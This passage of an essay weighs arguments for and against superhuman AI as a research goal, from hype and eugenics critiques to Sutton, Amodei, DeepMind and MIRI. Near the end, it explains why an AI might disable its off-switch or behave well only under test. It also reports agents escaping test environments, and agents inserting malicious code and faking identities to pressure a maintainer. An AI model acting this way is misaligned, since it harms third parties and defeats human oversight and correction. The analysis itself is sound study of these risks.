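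Vallor agrees with Bengio that putting powerful, unreliable AI into critical infrastructure and defence is dangerous, but she thinks he can say so without the word "superhuman". The laboratories could also drop the word, talk about "systems that outperform experts" instead, and build the same machines. People also say that a crane has superhuman strength without thinking less of humans for being weaker.

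Vallor's argument counts against the goal only if pursuing it would lower people's regard for one another even under a more modest name. The goal's definition might have that effect. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and a hospital that judged its nurses only by that standard would miss much of what patients value in them. Researchers could test whether building such systems makes employers think this way.

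### Prophecy, money and authority

The people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are often the ones building it. In the December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that their warnings are a strategy for gaining power. An executive who warns of extinction becomes someone governments have to consult. He can then justify enormous spending by saying that a less careful rival would otherwise build superintelligence first, and resist outside control by claiming a special responsibility. It also helps that researchers have promised human-level AI within about twenty years for decades, which is soon enough to attract investment but too far off for anyone to be held to the promise.

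O'Sullivan's main example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board tried to dismiss Sam Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions but had no formal control over the board, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned and board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company's mission had always been about profit. That goes too far, since employees might have believed in both the mission and Altman. But the episode is good evidence that a board meant to protect humanity could not overrule the people the company depended on.

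Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that the promise of AGI lasts because almost nothing can disprove it. Ordinary hype usually surrounds a particular product and fades if the product disappoints, whereas "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time. He lists nine uncertainties that keep it going, including what AGI means, when it will arrive, how it will make money and whether humanity will survive it.

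The goal of superintelligence suits venture capital, which funds companies that have no profits yet but might grow enormously. Belsunces Gonçalves points out that OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025 although AGI had no agreed definition. Warnings about AI can help its builders as much as promises can. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would cost lives, while others warn that AI might kill everyone, and both claims imply that humanity's future depends on the people who build it.

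People can check more than the theory implies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it might come as early as 2026. A long run of failed predictions would settle the matter, though a single one would not. Belsunces Gonçalves also compares AGI to nuclear fusion, as something always just out of reach, but the comparison looks weaker after AI's progress in 2026.

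Financial interest can also lead people to play down AI's dangers. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, which also builds AI, dismissed much of the talk about AI's future as speculative and wanted attention on current problems. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. Geoffrey Hinton, by contrast, warns of catastrophe, and he left Google so that he could criticise the industry freely.

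Even if O'Sullivan is right about the companies, his argument is mainly against letting them decide. A public laboratory answerable to a parliament could pursue the same goal. His argument counts against the goal itself only if pursuing AGI would draw resources away from better research whoever was in charge. O'Sullivan believes this is happening, because researchers who might have worked on explainable AI join laboratories that scale up language models instead. To establish this, he would need to show what those researchers would have done otherwise and that it would have been more valuable.

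### Eugenics and the problem of testing

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, look further back. Their 2024 paper names a family of seven ideologies "TESCREAL", after their initials. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation between the two, Torres explains them:

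- **Transhumanism** aims to enhance human beings radically through technology.
- **Extropianism** was the first organised transhumanist movement, in the 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism** expects an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI systems ever faster.
- **Cosmism** looks forward to colonising space and re-engineering the universe.
- **Rationalism** tries to improve how people reason.
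- **Effective altruism** uses evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible.
- **Longtermism** gives great moral weight to people in the far future.

Gebru and Torres trace the TESCREAL ideologies to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by selecting for supposedly better traits. Early eugenicists tried to control who had children, which would take generations to have an effect. Some of them also developed transhumanism, which proposed going beyond humanity. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, reports that they find the same discriminatory attitudes in these communities today, along with an obsession with IQ. They also say that sympathetic billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the movement. Gebru told Truthdig that most AI researchers laughed at such ideas a decade earlier, but that people who hold them now fund some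 of the leading companies. Quinn (2026), in *Disabling Intelligences*, recommends a book on AI and the "legacies of eugenics" as a reality check.

This account simplifies the history. Torres says that Ben Goertzel, a leading Cosmist, named AGI in 2007, but the term dates from 1997, and the wish for self-improving machines goes back to the Dartmouth proposal. Gebru and Torres also accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views.

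Even a complete history of the ideas behind superintelligence wouldn't show that the goal is wrong. The history would help the critics' case if it revealed a fault that persists, such as a habit of ranking all minds on one scale and then building systems that treat some people as inferior. The objection would then be to that fault, and the history would explain how it arose.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on AGI's history. An engineer who tests a lift knows what it is for, so she can overload it, cut the power and check that the brakes hold. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, Gebru and Torres write that undefined systems such as AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Nobody can say what a machine meant for everything should and should not be able to do, so nobody can write the tests. Jaiswal says the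 enormous training sets add to the problem, because developers are less likely to document or understand them. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with a well-defined purpose instead.

The argument that a general AI system is too broad to test adequately is similar to one of the six traps described by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, and it counts against the goal whoever pursues it. But it holds only if breadth makes adequate testing impossible, not just expensive. Hospitals test whether a new doctor can do the job, not everything she might do in life, and they could treat a general AI system the same way. Developers can also list harms, such as helping someone build a weapon, and test for each one.

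These methods help but leave gaps. Testing a system in a hospital shows little about how it will behave in a bank, and a list of harms includes only those that somebody has thought of. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 happened while OpenAI was evaluating the agents responsible. That supports Gebru and Torres, although they object to breadth, not superhuman ability. A mediocre chatbot sold for every purpose is harder to test than a superhuman chess program.

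### Recklessness on the way

*Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* uses the same break-in as its main example. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, wrote the piece in September 2026, the day after several Anthropic employees said that the kinds of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. He replied that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent machine, or whether it is possible. He expects cyberattacks rather than extinction, and blames them partly on the pursuit of superintelligence.

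Newport argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do. Millions of software developers use AI agents with few problems, but by his account OpenAI added dangerous features to such agents, removed restrictions and ran large numbers of them behind poor barriers. It did so, he says, because it wanted a high score on a hacking test that it saw as a step towards superintelligence. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He wants the laboratories to concentrate on useful products and follow ordinary safety procedures.

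Newport acknowledges the more mundane explanation that OpenAI was interested in selling shares to the public, and a good score would have shown off its model. But his contacts in the industry have persuaded him that belief in superintelligence matters more. Others can't easily check this, and commercial rivalry would probably have produced some of the same behaviour. Even a company with no interest in superintelligence might want to sell an agent that finds security flaws, and it would have to test the agent somewhere.

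A reader of his blog objected that models from Meta and the Chinese developer of Kimi K3 had also escaped their test environments, so the strange beliefs of two companies can't be the whole cause. But Meta has its own superintelligence laboratory, so we can't tell from its case whether the goal or the competition is to blame. The reader also argued that companies must test unsupervised agents because criminals and hostile states will use them anyway. That is a good reason to run the tests, but it doesn't justify running them behind weak barriers.

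Newport's criticism counts against the goal itself only if believing in it makes careful work unlikely even without commercial pressure. The criticism doesn't depend on his claim that superintelligence is out of reach, because if the goal were achievable, the temptation to cut corners would be just as strong and the accidents could be much worse.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out other concerns?

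O'Sullivan thinks the debate about superintelligence neglects people AI already harms. In Amazon warehouses, handheld devices direct workers' movements and track their bathroom breaks. Hundreds of thousands of content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, view images of abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them. He writes that every moment spent aligning an AGI that doesn't exist is a moment not spent on these harms.

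Many critics complain that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. *Nature* made this complaint in a 2023 editorial, and *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to it, quotes the editors' view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears of extinction must not distract policymakers. These critics assume that attention is limited and that one worry displaces another, but fear of one danger can also make people more alert to others.

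Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether these narratives distract individuals from immediate harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about existential risk. Others read five about immediate harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

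Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted these values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and some would probably have looked significant by chance.

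| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
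| Capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. Only the 0.42-point fall in the second study fits the critics' prediction. It narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in the third study also considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

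*worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the experiments to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true", but they are too limited to show that. Participants saw five headlines once, which is very different from years of news coverage. They also rated each risk separately, so they could express great concern about all of them, while a minister with one slot for a new bill has to choose. The headlines were about extinction, not the goal of building superintelligence, and a company could draw money away from other research by promising a wonderful superintelligence without ever mentioning extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more careful reading, in which the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation.

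### Funding, laws and research agendas

Swoboda and colleagues look for signs of distraction from present harms in investment and politics. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. His affiliation is a reason to check their evidence, but not to dismiss it.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Some critics say that talk of extinction contributed to this growth by making AI seem all-powerful. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT more likely caused both the investment and the fear. They also cite evidence that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding, and that public interest in the issues they work on held steady or grew. This suggests that support did not collapse, though those organisations might have received more if fewer donors had worried about extinction.

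Legislation provides some of the best evidence against the claim that the goal of superintelligence hides present harms. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised ones.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is more ambiguous. As Swoboda and colleagues point out, it addressed bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. But as O'Sullivan points out, its strongest obligations applied to very large models, whose developers had to share technical information with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

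Companies have sometimes benefited from a focus on the future. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, notes that the voluntary commitments the White House and leading developers agreed on that year applied only to models more powerful than any then available. When Altman testified to Congress, he proposed licences for future systems and largely avoided questions about privacy and copyright. O'Shaughnessy also worries that treating AI as a security matter moves decisions to bodies such as the National Security Council, where civil rights groups have no seat. These examples show how a focus on future systems could distract from present harms, but they don't show that Congress would otherwise have passed a privacy law.

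There is even less evidence about research agendas. O'Sullivan says that money draws young researchers towards superintelligence, and Gebru told Truthdig that the movement was getting in the way of her own work. But O'Donovan and colleagues found that very few of the researchers they surveyed named existential risk as their main worry. Comparing grants and job openings before and after 2023 would provide better evidence than any of these sources.

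Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased and abusive material from training data may reduce present harms but do little to prevent a catastrophe, so a developer with only one safety team would have to choose which problem the team works on.

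## The case for aiming at superhuman general intelligence

Defenders of superintelligence as a research goal argue that a shared aim coordinates researchers, that general methods beat specialised ones, that people are the only working example of broad intelligence, and that the benefits could be enormous.

### A shared aim

The coordination argument is that one ambitious aim helps people who will never meet work on parts of the same problem, and attracts money that a list of modest projects would not. Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes a related argument in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thinks fear of AI's dangers is not enough to motivate people, and that they also need hope, "something to rally people to rise above their squabbles".

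A distant goal can also show researchers which abilities today's systems still lack. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists some of these, including continual learning, which means picking up new skills on the job without losing old ones. A laboratory that wants a machine to match a human employee has to work on this, while a company that sells transcription software has little reason to.

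The goal deserves less credit for the investment if the money would have come anyway. Amodei himself thinks AI's basic development is probably inevitable because powerful market forces drive it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also deny that the goal has coordinated anyone, and say talk of AGI has instead mired the field in controversy.

Other sciences make progress without a single guiding goal. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, one of Amodei's main examples of a great discovery, came from research into how bacteria defend themselves against viruses. Some AI researchers even recommend abandoning objectives altogether. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) describes their alternative, novelty search, in which a program looks for whatever is new instead of whatever seems closest to a target. The steps towards a distant discovery often look nothing like it. Modern AI, for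 instance, depends on a type of chip that engineers first developed for video games.

*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* objects that novelty search does not reliably find stepping stones that a later run could reproduce. This matters less for scientists than for a computer program, because scientists publish their methods. The coordination argument is most convincing for problems such as continual learning, which many existing products don't need. It supports some ambitious shared aims, but not a single aim for the whole field.

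### The bitter lesson

Defenders also appeal to the history of AI methods. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards), concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". These methods are search, where a program examines many possibilities, and learning, where it improves with data or experience. The alternative is to build in what people already know about the task.

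His explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Researchers usually plan a project as if their computing power will stay the same, which would make human knowledge almost the only way to do better. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, it grows 3.4-fold during a three-year project, so a clever hand-written rule may still win. It grows about 58-fold in ten years and more than 3,000-fold in twenty, and by then a program that can use the extra power has usually overtaken one that can't.

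Sutton gives several examples:

- **Chess.** Most computer-chess researchers tried to use human understanding of the game. The system that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. The losers complained that this was not how people played.
- **Go.** Researchers spent years trying to avoid search by programming in knowledge of the game. Success came about 20 years after chess, when programs combined large-scale search with learning from games against themselves.
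- **Language.** In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. Statistics gradually took over the whole field of language processing, and deep learning later relied on human knowledge even less.

The lesson is bitter because the approach researchers favour succeeds at first and is satisfying to work on, but later stalls. Sutton calls the effort spent on it a colossal waste of time. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is less critical, arguing that programmers had to simplify the world to compute anything at all when memory was scarce, processors were slow and large datasets were impractical to collect.

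Large language models, most of which came after Sutton's essay, seem to confirm it, since they gained very broad abilities from a simple training task and a lot of computing. But they are an awkward example because Sutton wanted systems that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on human writing contains a great deal of what people have discovered.

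The more basic objection is that Sutton's lesson concerns methods, not goals. His examples are all systems built for one kind of task. AlphaZero learned both chess and Go by a single general method, but University of Notre Dame course slides point out that it cannot make coffee, order food at a restaurant or pass a philosophy course. A laboratory could accept everything Sutton says about search and learning and still use them only to predict the weather.

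The lesson also has limits as advice about methods. Genewein and colleagues, who work for a company that has profited from scaling as much as any, write that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess. Suppose each position allows 30 moves. Looking one move further then takes 30 times as much work, so a thousandfold increase in computing power lets a program look only about two moves further. With the same increase, a program that has learned to consider just the three most promising moves could look about six moves further. Better ideas about where to search can therefore matter as much as more computing power. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, agrees that Sutton's insight "keeps winning" but asks for which range of problems it will continue to win.

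Sutton's argument still gives defenders a reason to try for generality. If the same method works for chess, speech and vision, one system might learn all three and reuse what they have in common. But whether that generality is worth having depends on what people would do with it.

### People as the yardstick

Humans are the only known systems that can learn physics, cook dinner and negotiate a contract. They show that broad intelligence is possible, and their abilities provide ready-made tests for it. Even *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a sceptical draft book chapter on Stellenbosch University's website, says that human-level AGI seems possible in principle and that its usefulness for dangerous work and drudgery could justify taking some risks to build it.

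AI need not be limited to human ability. Genewein and colleagues list advantages that digital systems have over brains and that grow with computing power. Today's models can take in several books in seconds, and systems can pool what they learn. Training an experienced medical specialist takes years, but anyone with enough computers could copy an AI system along with everything it has learned.

The Stellenbosch chapter doubts, as Kelly does, that intelligence has a single scale. More ability might even hurt an animal if it used more energy or left the animal with more information to sort through. These doubts are a good reason to ask which human abilities a machine should exceed, and for what purpose. But people are still a useful comparison, because human institutions mostly want solutions to problems that people already work on.

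A harder problem is that people's abilities grow as their tools improve. In the extreme case, humans could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by comparing AI with people who have only the tools of a fixed date. They reserve "superintelligence" for a system that is superhuman in virtually every domain of human interest. As a rough standard, it should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and finish perhaps ten times sooner.

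Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that such comparisons ignore human tools doesn't apply to this definition. But we can't infer from the definition who would hold power once the system existed, because people would then have much better tools than they had in 2010.

### Four routes and seven obstacles

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which developers could follow at the same time:

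- **Scaling.** Developers continue as they have for the past decade. Nobody knows how much ability each increase in scale will buy.
- **New methods.** Researchers replace today's approach with something better. This is almost impossible to forecast.
- **Groups.** Many systems at human level work together, as people do in companies, and the group achieves what no member could. It's unclear which tasks this would suit.
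- **Self-improvement.** AI systems help to build their successors. The process might accelerate or soon run out.

The forecast for scaling comes from multiplying three annual trends. Hardware improves about 1.5-fold, investment in it grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same work to a third. Together these increase effective computing power about 11-fold a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would mean a ten-billion-fold increase. They acknowledge that each number is uncertain, and small errors in the annual rate compound into large ones over a decade.

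They treat the severity of seven possible obstacles as an open question, and give reasons why each might prove surmountable.

| Obstacle | How it could slow progress | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new material | Simulations and data that AI systems generate |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
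| Neural networks | Today's approach proves insufficient | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| Abstraction | Systems trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Learning directly from the world |
| Evaluation | Nobody can measure general ability above human level | Tests that AI systems create |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public anger lead to limits | Commercial and military competition |

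The abstraction obstacle affects the case for using people as a model. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on the usual amount of text, but including only science known before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation. If they are right, learning from people may take an individual system to human level but no further.

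How readers interpret the last row depends on their values. Genewein and colleagues list competition as something that might override a slowdown, but people who think superintelligence is too dangerous to build would see competition as an obstacle to a slowdown they want.

They also admit that we might not recognise a superintelligence if we had one. Ordinary tasks would not reveal it, since many lesser systems could do them too. Their own definition is hard to apply, because a direct comparison would take tens of thousands of experts ten years. People can rank chess programs far above human level by having them play one another, but nobody has an equivalent contest for general ability.

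This weakens the coordination argument. Researchers can work towards a distant goal without knowing exactly what it is, but they need some way to tell whether they are getting closer. Once machines surpass the best human experts, the comparison with humans that made the goal attractive no longer measures progress. A laboratory might then have to judge its systems by specific achievements, such as a new treatment or a better battery, which is close to what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to do now.

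### What a "country of geniuses" might achieve

Amodei gives the most detailed account of the benefits. He dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI", a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone for weeks, use a computer as a remote employee does and direct laboratory equipment. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed, forming what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

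He predicts that such a system would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He estimates that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. With many more talented researchers, he thinks, such discoveries could come ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. He doesn't predict a hundredfold increase, because cells take time to grow and some experiments have to be done in sequence.

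Amodei expects the results to include prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, at least 95% fewer cancer deaths and a human lifespan of about 150 years. Genewein and colleagues are more cautious and warn that even a superintelligence might not be able to cure ageing.

Amodei answers the objection that clinical trials would still take years by arguing that many are slow because the drugs barely work. Under the usual statistical formula, a trial of a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients for an equally clear result. This is a good answer for powerful treatments, but it doesn't help doctors find harms that take ten years to appear.

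He is less confident about wealth. His "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20% a year in developing countries, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. From his starting point of about $2,000 per person, 20% annual growth would give roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Only the ten-year figure is close to China's level, and it assumes the population doesn't grow.

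Much of this could happen without superintelligence. Amodei offers AlphaFold as a proof of principle, and he admits it is a narrow tool. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a given AI task falls fourfold a year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, even if the best systems never improved. Amodei would reply that he wants a virtual biologist that chooses the questions, designs the experiments and invents new methods, not just cheap tools for analysing data. This is probably the best argument for generality, because a specialised system speeds up one stage of research and leaves people to do the rest.

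### From capability to benefit

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a chapter from Stellenbosch, replies mainly to people who would accept higher emissions from data centres now in the hope that a superintelligence will later repair the climate. It argues that enthusiasts seldom explain how great intelligence would solve humanity's largest problems. Climate change and poverty persist partly because many people and governments would have to act against their short-term interests. A solution must work, be affordable, arrive in time and be morally acceptable to everyone, and such a solution may not exist.

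The chapter also presents a dilemma. A machine with the greatest possible intelligence in every respect might need so much computing that its answers would come too late. A more limited machine would be easier to build, but its designers might unknowingly leave out the ability the problem required.

Some of the chapter's scepticism about the technology is now out of date. The chapter expresses doubt that skill with language gives a system other abilities, such as scientific creativity, but AI systems built on language models have since proved important mathematical theorems. These proofs don't affect its point about coordination, because a proof's correctness, unlike a climate treaty's success, doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation.

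Amodei accepts part of this argument. "Intelligence may be very powerful, but it isn't magic fairy dust," he writes. He proposes asking how much additional intelligence would help with each task, as economists ask how much an additional worker would. An air force with no spare planes gains little from more pilots. Likewise, more intelligence would do little for particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. He also lists as limits the speed of the physical world, the unpredictability of complex systems, physical laws, and what people will permit. Unlike the sceptics, he thinks greater intelligence will gradually make it possible to get around many of these limits.

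His case is therefore strongest in medicine, where a vaccine can help a person whether or not governments agree on other issues. Even there, he guesses that only about half of the health benefits would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour peace or democracy, since it can help both sides in a conflict.

All these benefits also depend on people keeping control of the systems. In January 2026, Amodei published a sequel, "The Adolescence of Technology", which is mostly about what could go wrong. Fortune (2026) reports that he thinks powerful AI might arrive within one to two years and could be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he is still optimistic, but only if governments and AI leaders are candid with the public and take the dangers more seriously.

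## Those who say the goal is wrong because it can be reached

Amodei is building powerful AI even though he thinks it could be catastrophic. Another group of critics accepts much of his forecast and concludes that nobody should build it, at least not yet. They mostly agree with the laboratories about what superintelligence means and whether machines can reach it. The most uncompromising of them work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has spent two decades studying how to control very capable AI. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon.

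### From capability to danger

The argument has three steps. A capable AI system will pursue objectives that people can't fully specify. Whatever those objectives are, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown will usually help achieve them. And the more capable the system is, the harder it will be to correct.

Giving an AI system an objective is difficult in two ways. Outer alignment means choosing the right objective, which King Midas failed to do. Inner alignment means getting the system to adopt the chosen objective, and MIRI considers this the more basic problem. Engineers adjust an enormous network until its behaviour scores well in training, rather than writing its aims directly, and many different aims could produce the same good behaviour. Human evolution is the standard example. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people ended up craving sweet and fatty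 food, which was a good guide to nutrition before junk food existed.

The analogy with natural selection is loose, because nobody was checking what people wanted as they evolved, whereas developers can watch a system misbehave, change its training and try again. MIRI replies that some problems will first appear in systems so powerful that a mistake can't be undone, so developers would have to solve them on the first attempt.

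The second step usually takes the form of two theses from Bostrom (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine won't necessarily work out the right goals for itself. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals.

A simple calculation shows why a system might resist shutdown even without fearing death. Suppose its only aim is to write 100 reports, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off halfway through. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to write 95. If it disables the switch, which takes as long as writing two reports, it can expect to write 98. The result would be the same if it were making paper clips or vaccines. If its aim also included a penalty for touching the switch worth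 more than three reports, it would do better to leave the switch alone. So the second step depends on the first, and developers who could reliably install such a penalty would have less to worry about. But they would also have to think of everything else the penalty should cover, such as talking the operator out of using the switch.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that artificial agents are likely to seek power. Thorstad challenges these proofs in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Power can be useful to a system without the system pursuing it. Money helps with almost any human aim, yet most people don't rob banks. MIRI tries to show why a system would pursue power by considering what long projects require. When an opponent blocks its plan, the chess program Stockfish looks for another way to win. A system that can finish a year-long project would need similar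 persistence, because it would keep meeting obstacles, including anyone who tried to stop it.

The third step concerns how people correct a system. They now rate its answers and train it to produce more of what they like, which fails once they can't follow its plans. Retraining would also replace the system's aim, which gives it a reason to resist, or to behave well until it could resist successfully. Good behavior in a test would then reveal little. MIRI compares such tests to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to see whether they would abuse real power. Training a system not to express suspicious thoughts might only teach it to hide them.

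MIRI pictures a superintelligence as at least equal to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, doing nearly 200 years of thinking in a week. It could destroy humanity without malice, much as builders destroy the crabgrass on a construction site. Some optimists expect a superintelligence to keep people around because even a superior partner can gain from trade. MIRI answers that people stopped trading with horses once they had cars.

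The 90% figure doesn't follow from these steps, which contain no probabilities. Someone who gave each step an independent 80% chance of being right would get about 51%. Hinton has put the danger at 10% within 20 years and, on another occasion, at more than 50%. These numbers express little more than how worried each person is, but the case against the goal doesn't depend on a high one, since few people would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing.

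### Russell's replies to the unworried

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote the most widely used AI textbook, made a related argument in a 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He blames the danger on what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. Much of the article answers colleagues who saw no danger.

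Their most common response was that people could always switch the machine off. Russell thinks this is like planning to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by "just putting stones on the right squares", because a superintelligent machine would have foreseen an attempt to switch it off.

Russell also answers Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people aren't smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them. Felten's baseball example showed that one side can lead on every skill, and Russell's adds that a side can have this kind of power over another without such a lead.

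Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. The psychologist Steven Pinker trusted the safety culture of advanced societies to deal with any serious risk. Russell points out that this culture consists of people drawing attention to possible failures, which Pinker was asking them not to do, and that it did not prevent Chernobyl.

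LeCun argued that machines won't have destructive drives such as self-preservation unless people build them in. Russell answers with the same reasoning as in the calculation about the reports. Even without an instinct for self-preservation, a machine would have reason to avoid shutdown if shutdown would stop it from reaching its objective.

Brooks objects that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal without understanding the trouble it was causing people. Russell agrees that the program might understand this, but argues that the understanding won't change what it does unless its objective includes avoiding that trouble.

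An accident in July 2026 provided some evidence on this point. The UK government's AI Security Institute was testing how well AI agents could hack with their safety filters turned off. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes the institute's count of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts. None of the actions did any known harm. In October the institute reported the results of replaying the test. Telling one of the models that its target was a real, uninvolved person did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Newer models attacked less, but more often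 remarked that they were being tested.

These findings bear mainly on the first step. The model could identify the harm and cause it anyway, as Russell predicted and Brooks thought impossible, though on a far smaller scale than either had in mind. The findings are less relevant to the second step, because the agents were pursuing the task they had been given and nobody was trying to shut them down. The evidence on the third step is mixed. Newer models attacked less often, which suggests that correction still works, unless they behaved better because they had noticed the test.

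Russell's conclusion in 2019 was milder than MIRI's. He wanted researchers to replace the standard model with a safer design, but did not ask them to give up on machines that surpass people.

### Hidden premises and "goals of its own"

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski attacked the argument in a 2016 talk about Bostrom's book. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of the talk, lists six premises that he thinks a listener has to accept:

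1. Thinking minds exist, so they are possible.
2. The brain is ordinary matter, which a machine could in principle imitate.
3. Many other kinds of mind are possible, some of them far cleverer than ours.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. A machine mind would work at the speed of electronics, without years of schooling.
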